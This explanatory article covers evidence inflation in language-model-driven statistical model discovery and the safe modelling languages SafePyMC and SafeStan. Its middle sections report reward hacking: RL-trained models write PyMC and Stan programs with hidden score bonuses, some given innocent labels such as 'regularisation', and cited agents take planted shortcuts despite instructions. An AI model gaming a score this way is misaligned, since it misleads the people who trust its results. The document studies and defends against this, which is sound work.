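# Guarding AI-driven statistical model discovery against evidence inflation

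## How AI systems propose statistical models and how the models are scored

Automated statistical model discovery uses software to search for a statistical model that explains a dataset. Older systems searched a space of models that their designers had defined by hand. In newer systems, a language model reads about the data and writes candidate models as code, a separate program fits and scores each candidate, and the search keeps those with the best scores. Statisticians developed these scores for models fixed in advance. When a search tries to raise a score, the final score can overstate how well the data support the winning model. This overstatement is called evidence inflation.

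### Models, priors and programs

A statistical model describes, in terms of probability, how a dataset could have arisen. Its likelihood, p(y | θ), gives the probability of the data y for each value of the unknown parameters θ. Its prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over θ before the data are observed. For a coin that may be biased, θ is the chance of heads, and the likelihood of one particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails is θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶. A uniform prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Fitting the model means computing the posterior, p(θ | y), which is the distribution over θ given the data. For measurements on a continuous scale, p is a density and can exceed one, but the formulas keep the same form.

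A probabilistic program is code that defines such a model. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) lists the operations that a typical language for these programs offers. Sampling draws an unknown quantity from a distribution. Observing adds the log probability of a data point to a running total. Scoring adds any number the programmer chooses to the same total. The coin model needs only two lines, one that samples θ from the uniform distribution and one that observes the tosses.

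Languages such as Stan and PyMC come with general-purpose fitting algorithms, so whoever writes a model does not have to work out how to fit it. This suits language models, which write code reliably but would struggle to derive a new fitting method for every idea. A genuine model is normalised, meaning that its probabilities over all possible datasets add up to one. But Karwowski and colleagues point out that the common languages do not enforce this, so they will run a program that does not correspond to any genuine model.

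### The discovery loop

Most current systems follow a pattern that Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) set out in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. Their system, BoxLM, is named after Box's Loop, the statistician's cycle of building a model, criticising it and building again. BoxLM can write any model that PyMC can express, whereas its best-known predecessor, the Automatic Statistician, could only add and multiply components from a list written by human experts.

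Each round of BoxLM begins by prompting the proposer, a language model that writes candidate statistical models as programs. The proposer is a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The prompt contains the dataset as a table or a plot, a short description of what the columns mean, the best programs from the previous round, and written advice from a critic. The proposer sketches an approach in words, then writes programs, eight per round in the tests on real datasets. PyMC fits each program by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. Between 70% and 78% of the proposals ran well enough to receive a score, depending on the language model and on how the prompt presented the data.

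The score is either the log marginal likelihood or an estimate of accuracy on new data from leave-one-out cross-validation. A second language model, the critic, receives the leading programs with their scores, the mean and variance of their predictions, and the data. It writes a short note on what the models capture or miss, which goes into the proposer's next prompt along with the three best programs. The proposer then revises the programs, and the search stops after three rounds.

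Li and colleagues compared BoxLM's programs with programs by human experts on four real datasets and eight altered versions of them, some with simulated data and some with the column labels removed as well. BoxLM matched the experts on nine of the twelve. On the lengths and ages of 27 dugongs it scored 23.40 against the expert's 22.52, a difference within the noise, but on counts of peregrine falcons it scored well below the expert, at −173.11 against −142.19. These are leave-one-out scores, which the loop was designed to raise, and the proposer had the whole dataset in its prompt. That is reasonable for an exploratory tool, but a score from such a search does not mean the same thing as a score for a program written before anyone saw the data.

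Later systems still use this design. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, rebuilds the BoxLM loop as a baseline for a newer system, and the critic in *VESTA* (2026) still receives PyMC programs, plots of their predictions and leave-one-out scores. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, feed marginal likelihoods and residuals back to the proposer and also let the system choose the next experiment. Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, uses no separate critic. A general-purpose coding agent edits a single Stan file and runs an evaluation script that it cannot read. The agent then receives a score on hidden test data and warnings from the fitting algorithm, and keeps or reverts the change. It stops after three consecutive attempts without improvement, or after 20 attempts in total.

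Large Language Bayes, the method that Domke (2025) presents in a paper of that name, has no loop. A user describes a problem in plain language, including the types of the data but none of the values, and a language model writes about a thousand Stan models from that text alone. Domke fits each model that compiles, estimates its marginal likelihood, and averages the models' answers with weights that follow from Bayes' rule:

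p(m | y, t) ∝ p(m | t) × p(y | m)

Here m is a model, t is the user's text and y is the data. p(m | t) is the probability that the language model writes m given t, so it acts as a prior over models, and p(y | m) is the marginal likelihood of m. Because Domke samples the models from the language model, their frequency already reflects the prior, so the weight only has to include the marginal likelihood.

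In one of Domke's test problems, a user has recorded rain on 22 days and wants a forecast for the next. A plain average over all the generated models put the chance of rain at 0.573. The weighted average put it at 0.793, because one of the thousand models received essentially all the weight. Since a single weight can determine the forecast, it matters that the data enter this calculation only once. The proposer never saw the 22 values, so it could not have tailored the winning model to them.

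*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, which uses the same score inside a loop. ModelSMC keeps a population of candidate simulators, programs that imitate a mechanism such as a neuron's ion channels. At each iteration, if a few candidates hold most of the weight, it resamples the population, dropping low-weight candidates and duplicating high-weight ones. It then copies some candidates unchanged and has a language model rewrite the rest. For each rewrite, it gives the language model the task description, the code of the candidate's recent ancestors, and written diagnoses of how those ancestors performed. It then weights every candidate by its estimated marginal likelihood. The simulators have no likelihood formula to evaluate, so ModelSMC runs each one many times, trains or prompts a density estimator on the simulated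 outputs, and uses the estimator to calculate the probability of the real data.

In ModelSMC the scientist sets the priors on the parameters, so the proposer cannot tune those priors. It can still change constants in the simulator's code, and some of the neuron models that gained weight had a changed reversal potential for potassium. Wahl and colleagues explain that, in theory, a new model's weight should be its marginal likelihood multiplied by a correction, which is the probability of writing that model without feedback from the data divided by the probability of writing it with feedback. Language models do not give access to those probabilities, so ModelSMC omits the correction. The data therefore count twice, once in steering the proposer and once in the score. If feedback makes the proposer three times more likely to write a certain well-fitting model, the exact weight is a third of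 the one ModelSMC assigns.

### What the scores measure

The log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = log ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The log marginal likelihood is the log of the probability that a model gives the observed data after averaging over the prior. Bayesians often call it "the evidence". With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is the factor by which the data multiply the odds between them.

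Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, use a second way of writing the same number:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each data point given the points before it. Needless flexibility lowers the score because the model's early predictions spread probability over too many possible outcomes. The model must predict the first point from the prior alone, which is why Fong and Holmes warn that the score can depend heavily on the prior even when the posterior hardly does.

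If a wrong model is normalised and fixed before the data are seen, its marginal likelihood will only rarely be much higher than the true model's. Let A be the true model and B a rival. Over the datasets that A generates, the ratio p(y | B) / p(y | A) averages at most one, because weighting each ratio by p(y | A) cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of B's probabilities, which cannot exceed one. A ratio of 20 or more in favour of B therefore occurs in at most one dataset in 20. An automated search can violate either condition, by proposing a model whose probabilities don't sum to one or by choosing the model after seeing the data.

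Information criteria start from the best fit and subtract a penalty for complexity. A fitted model predicts the data it was fitted to better than it will predict new data, as Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) explain in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, and the penalty is meant to undo that optimism. Write θ̂ for the parameter values that fit best, k for the number of parameters and n for the number of data points. The two most familiar criteria are then

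AIC = −2 log p(y | θ̂) + 2k

BIC = −2 log p(y | θ̂) + k log n

The factor of −2 is a historical convention that makes lower values better. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict a fresh dataset of the same size. In large samples, tuning k parameters raises the fit to the data in hand about k/2 nats above the fit of the true parameter values, and lowers the fit to new data about k/2 nats below it. The gap is k nats, or 2k on the AIC scale. For one model fixed in advance, and close enough to the truth, AIC is about right on average over datasets. Gelman and colleagues stress that such corrections hold at best in expectation and can be off in any given case. They also note that the large-sample theory fails for mixture models, which proposers often write.

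BIC instead approximates −2 times the log marginal likelihood without requiring a prior. The terms it omits become negligible relative to those it keeps as data accumulate. If a fixed, finite list of well-behaved models includes the true one, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as n grows.

A held-out score tests the fitted model on data not used to fit it. The held-out log score is the average of log p(ỹ | y) over the test points ỹ, where p(ỹ | y) is the model's prediction after fitting to the training data y. Dürr uses the same quantity with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Only the true distribution achieves the best possible log score in expectation, so a model cannot gain, on average, by being more or less confident than the truth warrants. If nobody used the test points to write, fit or choose the model, the score is an unbiased estimate of its performance on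 further data from the same source. The estimate is noisier when there are fewer test points.

Small datasets leave little to hold out, and leave-one-out cross-validation is the usual answer. Its target is the expected log predictive density, or elpd, which Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) define in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* as the log score a fitted model would earn, on average, over a new dataset of the same size. The true distribution of new data is unknown, so the method leaves out each point in turn, fits the model to the others, and adds up the results:

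elpd(loo) = Σ log p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ)

For a fixed model, the leave-one-out estimate is nearly unbiased, though slightly pessimistic because each fit leaves out one data point. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) distinguishes the accuracy of a model fitted to the observed dataset from its average accuracy over all the datasets that could have been observed. The first is the relevant measure for a discovery system that has to recommend one fitted model.

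Leave-one-out cross-validation refits the parameters for each held-out point but does not rewrite the program. If the proposer had access to all n points when it chose the structure and priors, the held-out point has already influenced the model that predicts it.

### A worked example: 14 heads in 20 tosses

Domke tests Large Language Bayes on a coin that came up heads in 14 of 20 tosses. The same data show how the scores behave for two models. The first is a fair coin, with no free parameters. The second is a coin with an unknown bias θ, which has a uniform prior.

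The fair coin assigns every sequence of 20 tosses the probability (1/2)²⁰, whose logarithm is −13.86. The other model averages θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶ over all θ, which comes to 14! × 6! / 21!, or 1 in 813,960, with a logarithm of −13.61. The ratio is about 1.3 in favour of an unknown bias. Someone who began with even odds would end at about 56%. (Domke's programs model the number of heads and ignore their order, which multiplies both probabilities by 38,760 and leaves the ratio as it was.)

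The information criteria use the best-fitting bias, 0.7, where the log likelihood is −12.22. The penalty for one parameter is 2 under AIC and log 20, about 3.00, under BIC. Leave-one-out scoring predicts each toss from the other 19. If the held-out toss is a head, the other 19 include 13 heads, and the model predicts heads with probability 14/21. If it is a tail, the other 19 include 5 tails, and the model predicts tails with probability 6/21.

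| Score | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood (nats) | −13.86 | −13.61 | higher |
| AIC | 27.73 | 26.43 | lower |
| BIC | 27.73 | 27.43 | lower |
| Leave-one-out log score (nats) | −13.86 | −13.19 | higher |

All four scores slightly favor an unknown bias. After halving the AIC and BIC gaps to put them in nats, the scores fall into two pairs. AIC and leave-one-out, which both estimate predictive accuracy, have gaps of 0.65 and 0.67 nats. BIC and the marginal likelihood, which both concern the probability of the data under the model as a whole, have gaps of 0.15 and 0.25 nats.

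In this example, an error of three nats in the second model's log marginal likelihood would change the ratio from 1.3 to about 26, and a reader would conclude that the coin is almost certainly biased when the evidence barely suggests it.

### Where evidence inflation comes from

Evidence inflation occurs when a score overstates how much the data support a model because of how the model was written or chosen. The term applies to all the scores above, not only the marginal likelihood. Evidence inflation has three sources.

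A program's score is invalid if its probabilities over all possible datasets add up to more than one. The number it returns is then not a probability of the data, so it cannot be meaningfully compared with another model's marginal likelihood. Karwowski and colleagues call this way of raising a reported likelihood "likelihood hacking."

A proposer can fit a model to the same data that is later used to score it. Any constant the proposer picks after looking at the data is in effect a fitted parameter, but no score counts it as one. BoxLM's dugong program is a mild case. It gives the animals' final length a uniform prior between 0 and 3, which the proposer's comment in the code describes as "bounded by observed data". The marginal likelihood of such a program is inflated because the prior was set using the data being scored. This practice is harmless when the score comes from separate data.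 In one of Dürr's runs, the agent fixed the spread of the outliers at 10 after inspecting the training set, which is ordinary modelling practice because the test set used for scoring stayed hidden.

Picking the best of many candidates can also inflate its score. Every estimated score contains some luck, and the best of many estimates tends to have benefited from it, which statisticians call selection-induced bias. This can happen even when the program is correct and there is no peeking at the test data. On one of Dürr's synthetic datasets, the best model scored 1.401 on the hidden test data, where lower is better, while the true data-generating process scored 1.404. Dürr attributes the difference to mild overfitting of the test set through repeated attempts. The difference is trivial here, and it is visible only because the true process was known.

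How much an inflated score matters depends on how the system uses it. BoxLM, Large Language Bayes, ModelSMC and AutoStan use scores to rank or weight programs and leave the language model's parameters unchanged, so they can favour a defective program only if the model happens to write one. Karwowski and colleagues instead used the log marginal likelihood as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Defects that raise the score therefore become more common as training continues, whether or not anyone intended it. Karwowski and colleagues draw the same distinction between their setting and the earlier systems.

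The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a loop that puts the best programs and their scores into the next prompt also pushes the proposer towards whatever scored well, although this effect ends with the run.

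## Programs that raise their likelihood without fitting better

The two-line coin program from the previous section samples θ, the chance of heads, and observes 20 tosses. Adding 9.21 to the running total of log probability in a third line multiplies the probability of every θ by the same factor, so the posterior and the predictions for the next toss stay the same. But the log marginal likelihood rises from −13.61 to −4.40, and the program's lead over the fair coin grows from a factor of 1.3 to about 12,900. Karwowski and colleagues found this likelihood hacking when they trained language models to raise the log marginal likelihood.

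Modelling languages permit the third line because an algorithm that draws from the posterior only compares parameter values with one another, so any constant factor cancels. Modellers can therefore write a density in whatever form is convenient, and they use free score terms to add a custom prior or a penalty that the language lacks. The score term is called Potential in PyMC, and Stan, Pyro, NumPyro and Turing have equivalents. This freedom is harmless when only the posterior is needed, but it causes problems when a discovery system treats the constant itself as a score.

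### The total over all possible datasets

Write Z(y) for the likelihood that a program reports for a dataset y, after averaging over the unknown parameters. In a normalised model Z(y) is simply p(y). By Karwowski and colleagues' definition, a program likelihood-hacks if

M = ∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

for at least one setting of its inputs. The integral runs over every dataset that could have arrived, and becomes a sum when the data are discrete. The inputs are quantities the program takes as given, such as the predictor values in a regression. One bad setting is enough, Karwowski and colleagues argue, because training can steer a proposer towards it.

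When the total mass M is finite, it also measures the damage. Dividing Z(y) by M gives a genuine model, q(y), so that

log Z(y) = log q(y) + log M

The first term is the correct score for q. The second is a bonus that does not depend on the data. For the coin program with the extra line, M is about 10,000 and log M is 9.21.

A total M below one also meets the definition of likelihood hacking. Karwowski and colleagues accept that likelihood hacking does not always raise a score, whereas evidence inflation requires M to be above one.

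The definition excludes ordinary bad modelling, which is common. In *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), between 15% and 47% of the runnable programs that language models wrote from scratch were statistically misspecified. A typical error is using a Gaussian likelihood for data with many extreme values. Such a program can still be normalised, in which case its low score correctly reflects a poor fit, and a search will tend to drop it while keeping programs with a large M.

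### How a program gets a total above one

The table gives M for small cases of the main mechanisms.

| Program | Total mass M | log M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus of 9.21 | about 10,000 | 9.21 |
| Two densities added together, one observation | 2 | 0.69 |
| Chance of heads copied from three tosses | 8 | 2.08 |
| Gaussian observation counted twice, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 | −1.27 |
| Gaussian observation counted twice, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.82 | 1.04 |
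| 100 outcomes divided by 10, no correction | 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 |

A bonus can also vary with a parameter's value. One program from the training experiment described below had a term that added 10 nats when the chance of heads was close to one half and subtracted 1,000 nats otherwise. If the prior put 8% of its probability close to one half, the total mass would be 0.08 × e¹⁰, or about 1,760. The data in that experiment were three coin tosses, which have eight possible outcomes, all equally likely when the chance of heads is one half. Each outcome would therefore get about 220, the log of which is 5.4, close to the program's actual reward of 5.36. A term like this in effect replaces the prior with a new one that has not been divided by its total. If the new prior were divided by its total, the program would be a legitimate model with an unusual prior.

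Adding densities without weighting them is an easier mistake to make by accident. A proper mixture of two bell curves gives them weights that sum to one, such as a half each. A program that just adds the two densities has weights that sum to two. Its log-likelihood is 0.69 nats higher per observation than the equal mixture's, or 69 nats higher over a hundred observations, although it fits no better.

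A program can also compute a parameter from the data it is about to score. One of the PyMC programs applied the logit function, log(y / (1 − y)), to the tosses themselves to set the chance of heads. In exact arithmetic, that makes the chance 1 wherever the toss was heads and 0 wherever it was tails, so every dataset gets probability 1. The total over the eight possible datasets, M, is therefore 8. Dividing by 8 gives each dataset a probability of 1/8, the same as under the fair-coin model. The program therefore describes the coin no better than that model does, and its whole advantage in log likelihood is log M, or 2.08 nats.

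Observing the same data point twice is less profitable than it looks. It squares the density, and for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ the square integrates to

M = 1 / (2σ√π)

This exceeds one only if σ is below about 0.28. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate double counting with a standard deviation of 1, where the total is 0.28. Their example meets the definition, but by the formula above it loses 1.27 nats per observation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, double counting gains 1.04 nats per observation. Squaring also narrows the bell curve by a factor of √2, so the genuine model underneath is overconfident. Double counting can never raise the likelihood of coin tosses, because squaring a probability cannot make it larger.

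The threshold of 0.28 depends on the units of the data. Lengths with a standard deviation of 100 metres have a standard deviation of 0.1 kilometres, so double counting would lower the score in metres and raise it in kilometres. This points to a subtler source of inflation that requires neither double counting nor a score term.

A density is a probability per unit. Suppose a dataset holds 100 lengths in millimetres. One program models them directly with a bell curve. Another divides each length by 10 and fits the same bell curve on the centimetre scale. The two programs make identical predictions, but a density per centimetre is ten times as large as a density per millimetre. The second program therefore gains log 10, or 2.30 nats, of log likelihood for each length and 230 nats over the dataset. Its total mass over datasets in millimetres is 10¹⁰⁰ rather than 1.

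The remedy is to multiply each density by the derivative of the transformation, known as the Jacobian, which here is 1/10. Statisticians need the same correction when they take logarithms. *LOO-CV on transformed data* (2019) explains that a leave-one-out score for log y refers to a different density from a score for y, and that the Jacobian converts one into the other. *Jacobian correction to likelihood of transformed response*, a thread on the Stan forum, describes a case study that models the logarithm of the outcome and corrects for this by subtracting log y for each observation. The person who started the thread had trouble seeing where that term came from. Since even people who fit these models by hand can be puzzled by the correction, a proposer could plausibly leave it out.

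Rescaling data is also good practice, since fitting algorithms often run better on standardised values. A proposer could do it for that reason alone and gain 230 nats by accident. The definition covers this case as long as the form in which the data arrive is fixed, as it is in Karwowski and colleagues' work. If a system rescales the data once, before passing them to any candidate program, every program gains the same amount and the comparison is fair.

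### The training experiment

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, to write PyMC programs that model three tosses of a coin. For each dataset, they drew the coin's chance of heads afresh from a uniform distribution. At every training step they requested 800 programs, ran them, and rewarded each with its log marginal likelihood, capped at 20 nats. They estimated the marginal likelihood by sequential Monte Carlo, a method that gradually moves a population of parameter values, here 500, from the prior to the posterior. They trained the model in two runs with different random seeds, one of 29 steps and one of 28.

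Karwowski and colleagues trained the language model with Group Relative Policy Optimisation, which compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others written for the same prompt and scored on the same tosses, then makes above-average programs more likely. They did not scale the rewards by their spread, so an extreme reward had its full effect. They also left out the penalty often used to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Programs that failed to run did not affect training.

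The true model for these data is the coin model with a uniform prior. It gives each sequence of three identical tosses a probability of 1/4 and each mixed sequence 1/12, so its average reward is −1.94 nats. No normalised program fixed before the tosses can average more than that in the long run. Even a normalised program that is not fixed beforehand cannot earn a positive reward, because the log of a probability is at most zero.

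Three tosses have only 2³ = 8 possible results, so Karwowski and colleagues could test the definition directly. They ran a sample of the programs on all eight datasets and added up each program's eight reported likelihoods. They flagged a program if its total differed from one by more than 0.05, a tolerance that allows for numerical error. One program was not flagged because the bonus it added to its likelihood was just small enough to keep the total within that tolerance.

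This check runs the program and looks only at the totals, so it does not depend on how the inflation arises. Shortcuts are less reliable. Karwowski and colleagues also tried reading the value of the added term at a single posterior draw, but this missed two kinds of bonus that depended on unknown parameters, because the inflation appears only after averaging over those parameters. Simulating data from the model can also miss a bonus. According to PyMC's own warning, Potential terms have no effect on such simulations, so a program produces the same kind of simulated data with or without a constant bonus. However, the log-probability of the data, one of the totals PyMC reports, includes both the observed variables and the Potential terms.

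The full check quickly becomes impractical. Twenty tosses have more than a million possible results, and continuous measurements require an integral instead of a sum.

By step 5, both runs had produced programs that failed the check. The failure rate peaked at 12.5% in the first run and 20.0% in the second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Contained a Potential term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
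| Earned a positive reward | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Reached the cap of 20 nats | 5 | 12 |

A reward of 20 nats would mean that the program had assigned the data a probability of about 485 million, but a probability cannot exceed one.

These rows only approximate the amount of likelihood hacking. A program can use a Potential term harmlessly, and a positive reward can come from an error in the Monte Carlo estimate. Karwowski and colleagues audited 108 positive-reward programs from these runs, confirmed hacking in 86 and could not settle the other 22. Counting positive rewards also misses some hacks, such as copying the chance of heads from the tosses, which earns zero at most. The sum over eight datasets is the most direct measure, and across six runs without safeguards it flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs, or about 1%. The much higher peaks of 12.5% and 20.0% probably reflect small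 samples at particular steps.

Nearly all the high-scoring programs relied on a Potential term. The simplest added the constant 9.21 and gained 8.39 nats. Three programs, across both runs, used the same formula, −log p − log(1 − p), which grows without limit as the chance of heads p approaches 0 or 1. One program added a bonus and also observed the tosses twice, but the second observation used a uniform density, whose log is zero, so the program's gain came entirely from the bonus.

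Many of these terms had names that made them look legitimate. One that added about 138 nats at p = 0.5 was labelled as regularisation, the usual word for a penalty that keeps parameters from taking extreme values. Another, −10 log p, was called "bias_prior". In a related experiment on linear regression, the model added the log of the noise level, minus one, with a comment that this would improve identifiability. The program gave the noise level a half-Cauchy prior, which has an infinite mean, so the added term makes the total mass infinite.

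The language model may have learned these labels along with the construct from human code, where people normally use Potential for penalties and custom priors. That is a simpler explanation than concealment. Either way, a reviewer who skims the code for suspicious names will find none.

### Did training make it more common?

The experiment shows that a language model can write such programs and that the reward favours them. The evidence that training made them more frequent is weaker. One of the catalogued exploits, with a reward of 7.62 nats, appeared at step 0, before training could have had an effect.

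For comparison, Karwowski and colleagues sampled 200 programs from each of seven untrained models and ran a rule-based classifier over them. It flagged 0.79% of the programs overall, and between 0% and 2% for each model. But Qwen3-4B was not among the seven, and the classifier is a different test from the sum over eight datasets, so the rates before and after training are hard to compare. The abstract of the conference version says that training drove violations well above the untrained baseline. The revised text says only that the trained models discovered exploits within the first few steps of both runs, which describes the numbers better.

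A larger regression experiment by Karwowski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, for 200 steps to write Stan programs. The share of prompts for which the model wrote at least one hacked program rose slightly, but the 95% interval for the slope includes zero. The model settled on a few correct programs with ordinary scores, and by the end only about 5% of its programs were distinct. They report that they could not get the model to learn the high-scoring hacks it kept finding. Whether reinforcement learning amplifies a rare exploit therefore depends on how often the exploit turns up and how varied the model's programs remain during training.

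### Why fresh test data do not stop it

Held-out data protect against overfitting, but not against likelihood hacking. In the formula log Z(y) = log q(y) + log M, the bonus log M does not depend on y, so it is the same on the test set as on the training set. Karwowski and colleagues prove that maximising the held-out log score is a sound goal as long as every program is normalised. Without normalisation, the search can raise the score by increasing M instead of improving the fit, because the program under test also computes its own score.

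The Stan regression experiment shows this happening. The reward there was a held-out score. Each program received eight training points and was then scored on eight new points, one at a time, by

log Z(training data and new point) − log Z(training data)

The subtraction does cancel a bonus that the program adds once, whatever the number of data points, because that bonus appears in both terms. The 9.21-nat constant would therefore have no effect here, but a bonus that grows with each observation does not cancel.

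One surviving program used the sum of squared errors, with a plus sign, as its entire likelihood, so its score rises as its predictions get worse. It scored 1,841.57 per held-out point, against an average reward of −2.86. Since the score is a squared error, the program missed a typical point by about 43 units, in data where the noise had a standard deviation of 2.3. Its total mass is infinite because the score keeps growing as datasets get farther from the line.

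An evaluator can avoid the problem by computing the score outside the program. If the program had to supply simulated outcomes or a predictive distribution in a standard form, trusted code could compute the log score, and a bonus added inside the program would not affect it. Karwowski and colleagues instead leave the scoring in the program and restrict what programs may contain, using two checkers, SafePyMC and SafeStan.

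### Small models and permissive prompts

The main experiment used a small model on three coin tosses, and only about a hundred of more than 34,000 valid programs were high-reward cases. The prompt is a larger limitation, because its system instructions listed Potential and PyMC's interface for custom densities among the constructs the model was allowed to use. A model told that it may use a construct is likely to try it, and the experiment has no matching run with those constructs left out of the prompt. The rates of 4.6% and 3.6% are therefore weak evidence of how often a proposer would use score terms unprompted.

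Some prompts in the regression experiment went further. One included an example that scored the same data twice, under standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and introduced it as a "compact high-score pattern". Karwowski and colleagues say they made sure that the examples did not themselves score highly, and the arithmetic supports this. The product of the two densities has a total mass of 0.36, so copying the example loses about one nat per observation. But a program that the model later wrote has the same two lines, with one change that the model made itself. It multiplies the second log density by the slope of the regression, which can be negative, and a negative multiple of a log density rises as the fit gets worse.

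A larger, more capable proposer may write fewer careless programs because it knows more statistics, but it is also better at finding whatever raises a score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested current agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in the data. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced their mean rate of shortcut use by only 6.2 percentage points, and the rate stayed above 50%. The shortcuts were not in the scoring code, so the result does not measure how often the same agents would inflate a likelihood. It does suggest that neither a stronger model nor a prompt asking for honest programs would be enough protection.

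## Modelling languages that reject such programs

Adding up a program's likelihood over every possible dataset is practical only for very small problems, such as three coin tosses. Karwowski and colleagues instead define a small, restricted modelling language and prove that every program in it is normalised, so an evaluator only has to check that a program obeys the language's rules. Their checkers, SafePyMC and SafeStan, apply versions of those rules to PyMC and Stan programs.

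### The rules and what they block

The safe language keeps sampling, observing, conditionals and weighted mixtures. It restricts how a program may use data and add to its score.

| Rule | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Observe each data point exactly once, and do not use it before then | Counting a point twice, ignoring a point, computing the chance of heads from the tosses, rescaling the data inside the program |
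| Add no free score terms | Constant bonuses, bonuses that depend on a parameter, "regularisers" written as score terms |
| Observe data only under proper distributions, whose probabilities add up to one | Densities added without weights, custom densities with an unknown total |

A program that ignores a coin toss in its data in effect gives heads and tails probability 1 each, which doubles its total probability mass.

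Once a program has observed a data point, it may use the value freely. For example, a weather model can observe Monday's rain and then use it to set the chance of rain on Tuesday. This is the usual way to write a joint probability, as p(Monday) × p(Tuesday | Monday). But the model may not use Monday's rain to set the chance of rain on Monday. The earlier coin program gave every dataset a probability of 1 by using data in this way.

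### Why safe programs are normalised

The soundness theorem states that for every safe program, and for every setting of its inputs,

∫ Z(y) dy = 1

where Z(y) is again the likelihood that the program reports for dataset y. The proof starts with the smallest programs and then shows that each way of combining programs keeps the total at one.

1. A program that only samples or returns a value uses no data, and its total probability is one.
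2. A program that observes one data point reports a proper density at that point, which integrates to one.
3. Suppose one program runs after another. The first observes data y₁ and passes on a value, and the second observes different data y₂. For any fixed value passed on, the second program's likelihood integrates to one over y₂. That leaves only the first program's likelihood, which integrates to one over y₁.
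4. A conditional weights two branches, and both must observe the same data. Each branch integrates to one, so the total is that of the two weights together. The weights come from the program that decides the condition, which also has a total of one.

The third step depends on the rule that each point is observed once. If both programs could observe the same point, it would be impossible to integrate over the second program's data while holding the first program's fixed. Most of the technical work in the proof is justifying the order of integration.

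*Compositional Information Geometry of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) makes the same distinction in a different mathematical setting. Programs in its language denote probability measures unless a score operation is added, in which case they denote finite measures, whose totals need not be one.

### What a higher score means for a normalised program

Let h be the true distribution of new data and q the distribution that a program defines. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from h to q is

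KL(h ‖ q) = ∫ h(y) log [h(y) / q(y)] dy

It is the average number of nats by which the true distribution outscores q on data that the true distribution generates. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With M as the program's total mass, the expected score on fresh data is

E[log Z(y)] = ∫ h(y) log h(y) dy − KL(h ‖ q) + log M

The first term is the same for every program. In the safe language M is one, so the last term is zero, and a program can raise its expected score only by reducing the KL divergence between q and h.

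If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the KL divergence from the truth to the fair-coin model is 0.082 nats per toss, or 1.65 nats over 20 tosses. No normalised program written in advance can beat the fair-coin model by more than that on average. The constant bonus of 9.21 nats in the earlier example is more than five times as large.

### SafePyMC and SafeStan

SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model after the program builds it and before fitting. It rejects models that contain a Potential term or an unrestricted custom density, and models that do not tie their observations to the supplied data. These checks cannot be complete, because a Python program can alter PyMC's internal objects while it runs. They are also narrower than the rules of the safe language, because they allow a program to use the tosses to compute the chance of heads, provided it then observes the tosses in the normal way.

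SafeStan checks Stan source code before the program runs, and Stan's stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. The evaluator names the protected data variables. Each must appear exactly once on the left of a sampling statement, not as part of a larger expression, and the distribution must be built into Stan. SafeStan bans `target +=`, which adds an arbitrary term to the model's score, along with several less obvious ways to change the score. It also requires exactly one prior statement for each parameter. In Stan, a parameter without one gets a flat prior, which has an infinite total if the parameter is unbounded.

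Karwowski and colleagues designed SafeStan so that every program passing its full compiler check is normalised. Their theorem covers only their small language, which has exact real numbers and no recursion.

A checker also has to cover the number the evaluator uses. In AutoStan, as Dürr describes it, the agent's own Stan file computes a list of log likelihoods for the hidden test points, and the evaluation script averages over posterior draws to get the score. That list is separate from the running total, so a ban on `target +=` alone would not protect it. Adding 1 to every entry would improve the score by one nat per test point. The changes Dürr lists are all ordinary modelling changes, but the script cannot distinguish an improvement from such changes from one produced by altering the list.

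### How much the tests show

Karwowski and colleagues tested SafePyMC on 20 exploits, all of which it rejected, and one honest program, the coin model with a uniform prior, which it accepted. They had picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs in training, where nearly every hack used Potential, so banning Potential was enough to pass the test. One honest program is too few to estimate how often SafePyMC raises false alarms. SafePyMC also rejected all 116 programs with positive rewards among 37,339 valid programs from their training runs, but this again tests it mainly on the exploit it was built to catch.

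A lighter version of SafeStan, without the full compiler check, ran as a gate during 12 steps of reinforcement learning. The proposer wrote 4,800 PyMC programs, of which 250 failed to run. Software translated the rest into Stan for checking. The gate penalised eight programs. Five had only mentioned Potential in a comment, which cannot affect a score. The other three contained a score term, a branch that depended on the data, or both. No program failed translation in this run, but one that did would have kept its reward, so longer training could teach a proposer to write code that the translator cannot handle.

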